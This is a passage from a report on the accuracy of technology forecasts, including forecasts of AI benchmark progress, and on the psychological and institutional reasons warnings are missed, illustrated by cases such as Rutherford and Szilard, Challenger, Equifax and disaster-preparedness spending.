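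That is one old study, and effects may score lower partly because they are harder to judge afterwards. Mullins's results give its finding some indirect support. Economic forecasts did worst of the six subjects, at 18%, although most concerned growth and trade rather than a particular technology. Population forecasts did best, at 41%, so some social outcomes are easier to predict than others. Most people who will be alive in fifteen years have already been born, whereas an economy can change direction within months.

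### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner, because many forecasters now publish exact numbers for dates only a year or two away. They often predict scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly.

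| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

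The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, although two were easier than they look, because OpenAI's model o3 raised the best scores on those benchmarks around the time of the survey, from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench. The forecasts of revenue and public concern were much less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. An official who had lowered every forecast to correct for hype would have made the one for public concern more accurate and the one for revenue less accurate.

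The same group gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, and the written explanations suggest that many forecasters had underrated how much a model could help a non-expert. But events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one result is weak evidence of how well people judge these risks.

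Other panels have forecast too little progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

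The example is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader commented below the report that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and the expert forecast for 2026 was wrong by about three problems. But the conclusion has other support, since the institute had reported in September 2025 that both experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

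A later forecast collected by the institute can soon be checked too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a task takes a human. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

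Some forecasters have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

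The group graded its own forecasts, and its score depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. On METR's measure, progress ran at 104% of the forecast pace using the group's underlying model, or 66% using the graph it published, which contained an error. The group also says that during 2025 it pushed back its expected dates for advanced AI, but this is a change of opinion, and nobody can score the new dates until they arrive.

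These results are consistent if actual progress has fallen between the cautious panels' forecasts and the boldest scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches roughly that conclusion from 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

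Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees about what to measure. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. He says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Both writers could be right if test scores have risen faster than most people expected while AI has improved more slowly at messy work. An employer or a labour ministry could then have an accurate benchmark forecast and still be unsure how many jobs would change.

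### What policy can ask of a forecast

Forecasts one or two years ahead can help a government decide when to have staff, tests and draft rules ready, if they concern a measured capability that has followed a steady trend. The government should still allow for error, because the median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low after only one year. Broader predictions are less accurate, even a year ahead. Of the 69 year-ahead predictions graded in the annual State of AI Report, 33 were full successes by the report's own assessment.

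Forecasts beyond ten years are better for deciding what to prepare for than for deciding when. In Mullins's sample, a third of the forecasts from quantitative trends had not come true when checked. The rest were wrong about the date by 5.4 years on average, and expert forecasts by ten. A law that takes effect in a fixed year because of such a forecast may well start several years too early or too late. Lawmakers can avoid depending on the date by having the law take effect when a product passes a defined test.

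Forecasts of social effects have the weakest record and have been tested least, yet regulators depend on them most. A regulator usually wants to know what will happen if it permits a product and what will happen if it doesn't, but it can only observe the result of the option it chooses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse.

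A correct forecast of what will follow a policy may still mislead people about the policy's effects. If governments tend to restrict a drug only after doctors report injuries, a forecaster could rightly expect more reported injuries in countries that restrict it, even though the restrictions did not cause them. Policymakers need an estimate of what the restriction itself would change, and a record of predicting elections is little evidence that a forecaster can provide one.

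Hit rates can also undervalue warnings. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. If chemists warn that a fuel additive will poison children and the government bans it in time, the children stay healthy and the prediction looks wrong. But anyone whose warning was mistaken can use the same reasoning as an excuse. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts, how soon, and which early signs would show that they were wrong.

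## Errors of individual judgement about new technologies

People sometimes misjudge a new technology even though they had enough information to do better. Psychologists have studied habits of mind that could explain this, but nobody seems to have published a standard list of such errors. The closest is the "Technology Management Ailment Matrix" in *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2023). The matrix helps firms find imbalances in how they develop technology, and one of the ailments it includes is "future technology myopia". Because it was made for firms and not whole societies, this report uses its own grouping.

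### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases of people who had wrongly declared something impossible. He blamed some of these mistakes on a failure of nerve, in which people have the facts but cannot believe what follows from them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke blamed other mistakes on a failure of imagination, in which people reason correctly from what they know but won't admit that an undiscovered fact could change the answer. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemistry of the stars, but the spectroscope later allowed them to do so.

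Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to foresee the spectroscope, which he thought nobody could have imagined in 1835. Comte's mistake was to say "never" when he could have written that no known method would work, which was true and would have left the question open.

Failures of nerve are easier to avoid. In the late 1940s the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the impossibility of getting to the moon as an example of something "we all believe". The political scientist Hellmann points out that in 1919 the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published calculations about reaching the moon. People can also predict less in public than they privately expect. H. G. Wells admitted in a preface to his novel *The World Set Free* that he tended to date events too late, partly from "a desire not to shock the sceptical reader's sense of use and wont". He reckoned that military aircraft had arrived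 about 20 years earlier than he had forecast.

Clarke drew from his cases the half-joking law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Like other collections of famous mistakes, his cases can't show how often scientists are wrong, because they leave out correct judgements, such as physicists' centuries-old view that perpetual motion is impossible.

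In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suggested that failures of nerve had become less of a worry in AI because researchers and users had grown used to thinking that AI could help with almost any problem. Later forecasts cast doubt on this, as expert panels underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks even though data on earlier progress were public.

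### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

Clarke's other famous example of a failure of imagination is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford's full remarks were more careful. According to the report in the Times, which the physics blog Backreaction reprints in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A single proton might release much more energy than it carried, he said, but on average the experimenters could not expect to gain energy this way. Suppose that each hit returns 50 times the proton's energy, but only one proton in a million hits a nucleus. The experimenters then get back

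50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.005%

of the energy they put in. Europhysics News (2011) accordingly judges his remark true of a single reaction. But some newspapers lost the detail. The Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech and thought of a way around the difficulty. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each reaction could cause two more, and nobody would have to keep supplying particles. About 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. Szilard did not know of any such element. In a recollection in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, he says he did not even see what experiments would find one.

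Szilard was right about the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but wrong about most of the details. The patent he applied for in 1934 described reactions in carbon and beryllium that would not have worked. By December 1938 he had given up and written to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that German chemists had split uranium. A physicist who dismissed the patent in 1935 would have had good reasons, and a government could not have funded every equally speculative idea.

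If Rutherford meant what he said, he made the same mistake as Comte. He had shown that one method would fail and spoke as if he had ruled out all of them. But the historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. *Atomic Anatomy*, in Science News, also reports that he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. Evidence that he had this fear does not establish that it was why he said "moonshine".

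A different error is to treat an unlikely event as one that needs no attention. In early 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, answered "Nuts!" when he heard Szilard's suggestion that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Asked to explain, he put the chance at 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, by If Anyone Builds It, retells the story as part of a campaign about the dangers of AI. Fermi's estimate may have been sensible, and he soon ran experiments to test the idea, but his first answer made an error that a better forecast would not have corrected.

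### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. People who extend such a trend by intuition tend to add about the same amount each time, so their estimates fall far short. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it without calculating. Often two-thirds of participants gave estimates below 10% of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

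Suppose a city has 100 delivery drones, and a year later it has 200. An official who expects 100 more each year predicts 100(1 + n) drones after n years. If the number instead doubles every year, the city will have 100 × 2ⁿ.

| Years from start | Straight-line guess | True number | True number ÷ guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,200 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 800 | 12,800 | 16 |
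| 10 | 1,100 | 102,400 | 93 |

At one safety inspector for every 100 drones, the official plans for 11 inspectors, but the city will need 1,024. She would do much better by revising her forecast every year, adding the latest year's increase to the current total. This gives 75% of the next year's true number. A 25% shortfall would be inconvenient, but the city could fix it by hiring more inspectors.

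Later studies have found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and still estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast cases had grown, and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing.

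Real growth does not stay exponential, however. If the city has room for only 5,000 drones, the straight-line guess for year 10 is too low by a factor of 4.5, but a guess that extends the doubling is too high by a factor of 20. The experiments test whether people can continue a given curve. A forecaster also has to judge how long the curve will last, and someone who has just learned about exponential growth may judge that worse than someone who hasn't.

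### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Electric power seems to fit this pattern, since its productivity gains took a long time to appear.

According to Amara's law, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Underestimating exponential growth would not produce this pattern by itself, because the forecasts would never be too high. People must also expect early growth to be faster than it is. For example, if a technology's effect after t years is 2ᵗ and excited observers expect 1 + 3t, then after one year they expect 4 and get 2, and after three years they expect 10 and get 8. After four years they expect 13 and get 16, and after ten years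 they expect 31 and get 1,024.

No systematic test of the law seems to exist. A test would need short-run and long-run forecasts of the same technologies' effects, with the technologies chosen before anyone knew which would matter. The large studies of old forecasts mostly scored whether and when a technology arrived, not whether people had overrated its effects. Recent AI forecasts give mixed support for the law's short-run claim, since company leaders expected some developments too soon while other forecasters underestimated revenue.

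Arthur C. Clarke's predictions show why examples are not enough to establish Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In a magazine article about life in 2001, written around 1970, Clarke predicted that within ten years people would read any newspaper in the world on a screen at home. He was right about the screen but too early by well over a decade, as Amara's law would suggest. In the same article he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and that specially bred animals, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, could end the servant shortage. Technologies that never arrive are overestimated in the long run as well, but few people remember them when they quote Amara.

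### One's own project and the nearest familiar case

People often underestimate how long their own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students finishing a thesis when they would submit it. On average the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. The psychologists attributed the error to people imagining the steps of the plan and forgetting how long similar work took them before.

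In the nineteenth century, the British government gave Charles Babbage £17,000 to build a mechanical computing machine, but he never finished it. Clarke attributed this to the engineering of the day, which could not make the parts accurately enough. Babbage had understood automatic computing a century early, which shows that a person can foresee a technology and still misjudge how hard it will be to build.

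Developers can also be too optimistic about the harm their work might do. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking researchers to describe the possible harms of their papers, and Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the resulting statements. In one, the researchers wrote that if their method failed, there would be no negative ethical or societal consequences. Other researchers left misuse for engineers and users to deal with, or wrote what amounted to a sales pitch. As a reason to doubt such assurances, Boyarskaya and colleagues cited general software for detecting emotion in text, which developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. They did not count how many statements showed each attitude, so their study does not show how common these attitudes are.

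A related error is to judge a new technology by an old one, as people did when they saw railways as feeders for canals. Clarke tells of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who said that Americans needed the telephone, but the British did not because they had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer was judging demand by how many messages people sent at the price and speed of a messenger on foot. Early critics of the car made a similar mistake when they said it would be of little use because there were no roads outside the cities.

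A superficial resemblance to a past event can affect the advice people give. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), Gilovich had students of international conflict read about an imaginary crisis. Some versions contained irrelevant details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees travelling in boxcars, while others contained details that recalled Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more intervention. Comparing a technology with an older one can still work, as it does when predicting the exhaust of a new petrol engine from that of earlier ones. The Post Office engineer's comparison of the telephone with messenger boys failed because people use a telephone for things they would never send a boy to do.

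### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely several outcomes had been. Those who had read that a given outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

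Hindsight bias can affect how people judge past decisions about technology. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave participants evidence about whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. An inquiry into a harmful drug could judge its regulator in the same way.

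The bias also affects the examples in this section. Someone who knows about Hiroshima can easily see Szilard as a prophet and Rutherford as a fool. The bias affects memory too. The historian Lisa Jardine notes in *A Point of View* that Szilard gave two accounts of how he had his idea. In one it came to him on the day he read about the speech, and in the other it took weeks. She warns against trusting a story that suits its time so neatly. It is fairer to judge past foresight by documents from before the outcome. The case against DES meets this standard because the 1953 trial results predate the cancer cases.

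### Hype, panic and vivid scenarios

People can also expect too much of a technology or fear it too much. A government that believes hype may subsidise a product nobody wants, or spend years writing rules for one that never arrives. It may also ban a useful technology in a panic.

*Irresponsible Research and Innovation* (2018) blames hype on sensitivity to peers and rewards. People repeat a claim because impressive colleagues have endorsed it and because they fear missing out. The article quotes a consultancy's forecast that companies which dealt with every aspect of "big data" by 2015 would beat unprepared competitors by 20% on every available financial measure. Such a claim is attractive and almost impossible to check, since nobody can say which companies qualify. The article's evidence is thin because it relies on brain studies of adolescents and does not test anyone involved in hype.

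The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", in which expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover as people learn to use it. *Irresponsible Research and Innovation* notes earlier analyses that found little empirical or theoretical support for the model. The model can also mislead investors in a failing technology, who may take a collapse in expectations as a sign that recovery is next. Luu found a simpler fault in several well-known futurists, who overstated the facts in favour of technologies they liked.

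Fear can spread in similar ways. Sociologists call it a "moral panic" when the media, experts and the public treat something as a much greater threat to society than it is. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben cites the paediatrician Mary Preston, who in 1941 declared more than half of the children she had studied severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Later generations worried about television, video games and then social media. Orben argues that researchers start again with each new technology and usually finish after the public has moved on to the next.

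A fear is a panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger, and someone has to check whether it is. People who worried about lead in petrol were right, but a company that could dismiss them as hysterical did not have to answer them. Earlier fears about radio did not come true, which is some reason to doubt similar fears about another medium. But it is weak evidence about social media, which children use in different ways and for different purposes.

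A general feeling about a technology can distort people's judgements of both its risks and its benefits. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Participants who read that the benefits were high tended to think the risks were lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. Those who read that the risks were high tended to think less of the benefits. But a technology can have both large benefits and large risks, as cars do.

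A detailed story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

so each detail added to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it the same. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters and planners at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave an estimate more than three times as high, although its scenario was only one of the ways in which relations could break down.

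A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Its outcome may still be likely, though, because it can come about in other ways. In the chapter "The New Source of Energy" of H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist named Holsten unlocks atomic energy in 1933. The novel then has a world war with atomic bombs in 1956. A reader in 1914 would have been right to bet against each of these details, but atomic bombs were developed by another route and used in 1945, 11 years earlier than in the novel.

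### Evidence from experts and officials

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, not the experts who approve drugs or license reactors. Experts might avoid these errors because of their training or because they use calculations instead of guessing.

The strongest evidence that experts make these errors concerns hindsight and vivid scenarios. Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave 75 practising doctors the same medical case. Those told that an unlikely diagnosis had proved correct said they would have given it a far higher probability than the doctors who were not told actually gave it. The forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied misjudged vivid scenarios in their own field. Feelings also affect experts' judgements. Slovic and colleagues found that members of the British Toxicological Society, too, tended to rate whatever they judged more beneficial as less risky.

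Experts clearly produce optimistic plans, but the cause is in dispute. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten exceeded their estimated cost, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that the planners were mostly lying to get projects approved. If they are right, training planners to notice their own optimism would accomplish little, and governments should instead penalise bad estimates.

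The link between misjudging exponential growth and expert error is mostly presumed. For years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. This looks like the straight-line error, but the agency's analysts used models rather than intuition, and the agency says its scenarios describe what would follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. Analysts who fit a curve to data do not necessarily make the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria found, but a minister who reads the analysts' report might still make it.

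Direct experiments on policymakers are rare. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens. They were more inclined to keep spending on a project because of what they had already spent, and to choose whichever policy was presented as the status quo. None of the tasks involved foreseeing a new technology's effects, so the results are weak evidence of whether politicians would miss a warning. They do suggest that a politician who has backed a technology will find it harder than most people to withdraw.

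## Why institutions miss or ignore warnings

Warnings about a technology often come from people with little power, such as factory doctors or junior engineers. A warning prevents harm only if it reaches people with the authority to act, and they believe it and act on it successfully. Some warnings fail because individuals misjudge them. Others fail because nobody in the organisation is responsible for them, or because the people who could act would lose by doing so.

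### Merton's list and Diamond's four stages

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why deliberate actions have unexpected results. Two of his explanations are ignorance and error, such as assuming that a method will work again because it worked before. Another is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the direct result of an action so badly that they do not consider its other effects. A mine owner who needs this month's copper may never ask where the waste will go. People may also act because their values demand it, and consider the consequences irrelevant.

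Merton's last explanation was the self-defeating prediction, which fails because people act on it. He thought that Marx's prediction of growing poverty had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend. A more recent case may be programmers' warning in the 1990s that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, but countries that did much less also had few failures, so the warning may have been exaggerated.

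The geographer Jared Diamond studied whole societies, including ones that could foresee their problem. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), he divided their failures into four stages.

| Where a society fails | One cause | Diamond's example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating a problem | No past experience of it | Settlers from wetter regions put out every forest fire in the American West, so dead wood built up and fed bigger fires |
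| Perceiving it | Slow change hidden by yearly ups and downs | Global warming |
| Trying to solve it | Some people gain from the problem | Montana mining companies that declared bankruptcy to avoid cleaning up |
| Solving it | Too little effort, too late | Foxes and rabbits in Australia |

Diamond considered failure to try perhaps the most common of these failures, and the most surprising. He attributed much of it to the way gains and losses are spread. Suppose a cheap chemical saves one company $10 million a year and costs each of 20 million people $2. The public loses four times what the company gains, but the company will pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting for $2. He added that leaders are more likely to act when they cannot escape the harm themselves. In the Netherlands, rich and poor people alike live below sea level, and the country spent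 billions on barriers after floods killed nearly 2,000 people in 1953.

Diamond's most famous example is Easter Island, where he said the islanders cut down all their trees and their society then collapsed. A 2024 study of ancient islanders' DNA casts doubt on the collapse, because it found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. Diamond's stages do not depend on this case, but they are a checklist, and he did not measure how often societies fail at each one.

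### Warnings that never reach the person who decides

Diamond gives distance as one reason people fail to perceive a problem. The largest timber company in Montana had its headquarters in Seattle, and its executives could easily have been unaware that weeds were overrunning the company's land. Another reason is what he calls "creeping normalcy." When conditions get slightly worse every year, people compare this year with last year and see little change.

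Institutions can miss a warning or ignore it, and both failures contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned the evening before the launch that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. All seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that damage to the seals had come to seem acceptable because earlier flights had survived it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

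A warning can also reach hundreds of people and still miss the one who needs it. In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a software package for websites. The credit-reporting company Equifax emailed the alert to about 400 employees. A US Senate investigation found that the developer who knew Equifax was using the package was not on the mailing list. His manager was on the list but did not forward the alert. Hackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people.

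Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, cited Equifax as a case of "diffusion of accountability" in a talk covered by MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. When several people share the duty to respond, each can assume that someone else is doing it. Equifax already had the right information and a known repair, so more forecasting would not have helped. It needed one named person who had to confirm that the repair was done.

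### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy collected many more such cases in *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert who correctly foresees a disaster but fails to persuade anyone a "Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. One of their examples is Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded, before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, that its levees could not withstand a powerful hurricane.

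The book offers a checklist called the "Cassandra Coefficient", which Richard Clarke summarises in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. It has four parts:

- the person giving the warning, who should be a proven expert working from data
- the issue, which officials may dismiss because it seems too strange or too large
- the decision-makers, who may share responsibility with others, have a different agenda or dislike the remedy, for instance because it means higher taxes
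- the critics, who may have a career or money invested in the accepted view

Clarke gives the name "first occurrence syndrome" to the habit of dismissing a danger because it has never happened in living memory. The reasoning is weak because a career is short. A flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a chance of

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

of not occurring during an official's 40 years at work. Most officials facing such a risk will retire without seeing the flood, and their experience can tell them very little about it. A new technology has no record of disasters at all, so anyone who waits for a precedent will dismiss every warning about it until the first disaster.

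Clarke says officials can recognise genuine Cassandras in advance because they give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. This is a sensible test that would exclude many cranks. But he and Eddy chose most of their cases after the disaster had happened, and we cannot tell from those cases how often similar warnings are false.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 serious warnings a year and 10 of them are true. Suppose also that 90% of the true warnings come from data-driven experts who invite criticism, and that 30% of the false ones do too. The agency would select

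0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 990 = 9 + 297 = 306 warnings,

of which only 9, about 3%, are true. Someone who studied the ten disasters afterwards would find that an expert of this kind had predicted nine of them, and might conclude that the agency had been blind. The agency could still be wrong to ignore all 306, if checking each one is cheap and a disaster is expensive.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* makes this objection from experience in investing, where thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble and the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones to tell apart. The reviewer also tried the checklist on Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the book's cases. The person giving the warning scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the checklist would have given the case fairly low priority. A better test would compare warnings that officials heeded with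 ones they ignored. The book contains one such pair, since a Japanese expert persuaded a nuclear operator to protect its plant against a large tsunami. The only difference the reviewer could find was that this expert seemed more confident, or louder.

Two later outcomes support the objection. Diamond told his audience in 2003 that someone had released 32 foxes in Tasmania and that the government had delayed dangerously before responding. The state then spent about a decade and tens of millions of dollars hunting foxes without catching any, and some scientists doubt that a population ever existed. In his 2017 talk, Richard Clarke said that the sea could rise six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075. It is rising by less than half a centimetre a year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's main projections for 2100 are roughly a metre or less.

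Clarke and Eddy's scheme is therefore more useful for explaining why an organisation ignored a warning than for deciding which warnings to believe. They propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no other part of government covers. The reviewer thinks the office is cheap enough to try but doubts it would make much difference.

### What voters reward

Politicians who believe a warning may gain nothing by acting on it. Caillol (2024), in *Overcoming the Cassandra syndrome*, reviews more than 17 years of forecasting at LEAP, a European think tank, and concludes that policymakers were hard to influence however good the foresight was. Elections provide stronger evidence, because LEAP was judging its own foresight and its advice may have been less persuasive than it thought.

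*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. It looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, won no detectable votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

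Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. An extra 1%, or $6.7 million, reduced damage by about $49.4 million in one four-year presidential term, which is $7.37 for every dollar. The benefit continues in later terms, but it shrinks because flood defences wear out and because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. They allowed 26% a term for wear and 17% for interest, which gives a total of

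7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

for each dollar spent. The figure is rough. The standard error of their estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27, and the next project may do less good than the average one if governments choose the most urgent projects first. But even the bottom of that range is a good return.

Some of Healy and Malhotra's own tests count against short-sightedness as the reason voters ignore preparedness, even though the study's title calls voters myopic. Voters ignored preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Relief did not win noticeably more votes when Healy and Malhotra counted only the final year before the election. The clearest difference was that voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief spent on public work such as clearing debris. If voters ignore preparedness because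 its benefits are shared, longer terms of office would do little to encourage it.

Voters may also care more about preparedness than politicians think. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators could win votes by funding preparedness. Both studies could be right if people value preparedness when they hear about it but rarely do, because the news doesn't cover floods that didn't happen.

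Storms and floods are familiar, and the government had decades of data on them. A politician deciding whether to prepare for harm from a new technology has less evidence to show the public, and the people who would benefit from preparation may not know who they are. The incentive to wait is probably stronger for new technologies, although Healy and Malhotra did not test this.

### Choosing the hopeful estimate

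When scientists are uncertain, officials have a respectable reason to do what an industry wants. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described how this happens in fisheries in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993). Suppose scientists think a fishery can sustain a catch of between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes a year. Boat owners and canneries press for 300,000, and a minister who agrees can say the figure is within the scientific range. If the true limit is 200,000, the fish decline. But fish numbers also vary naturally, so for years nobody can prove that fishing is responsible.

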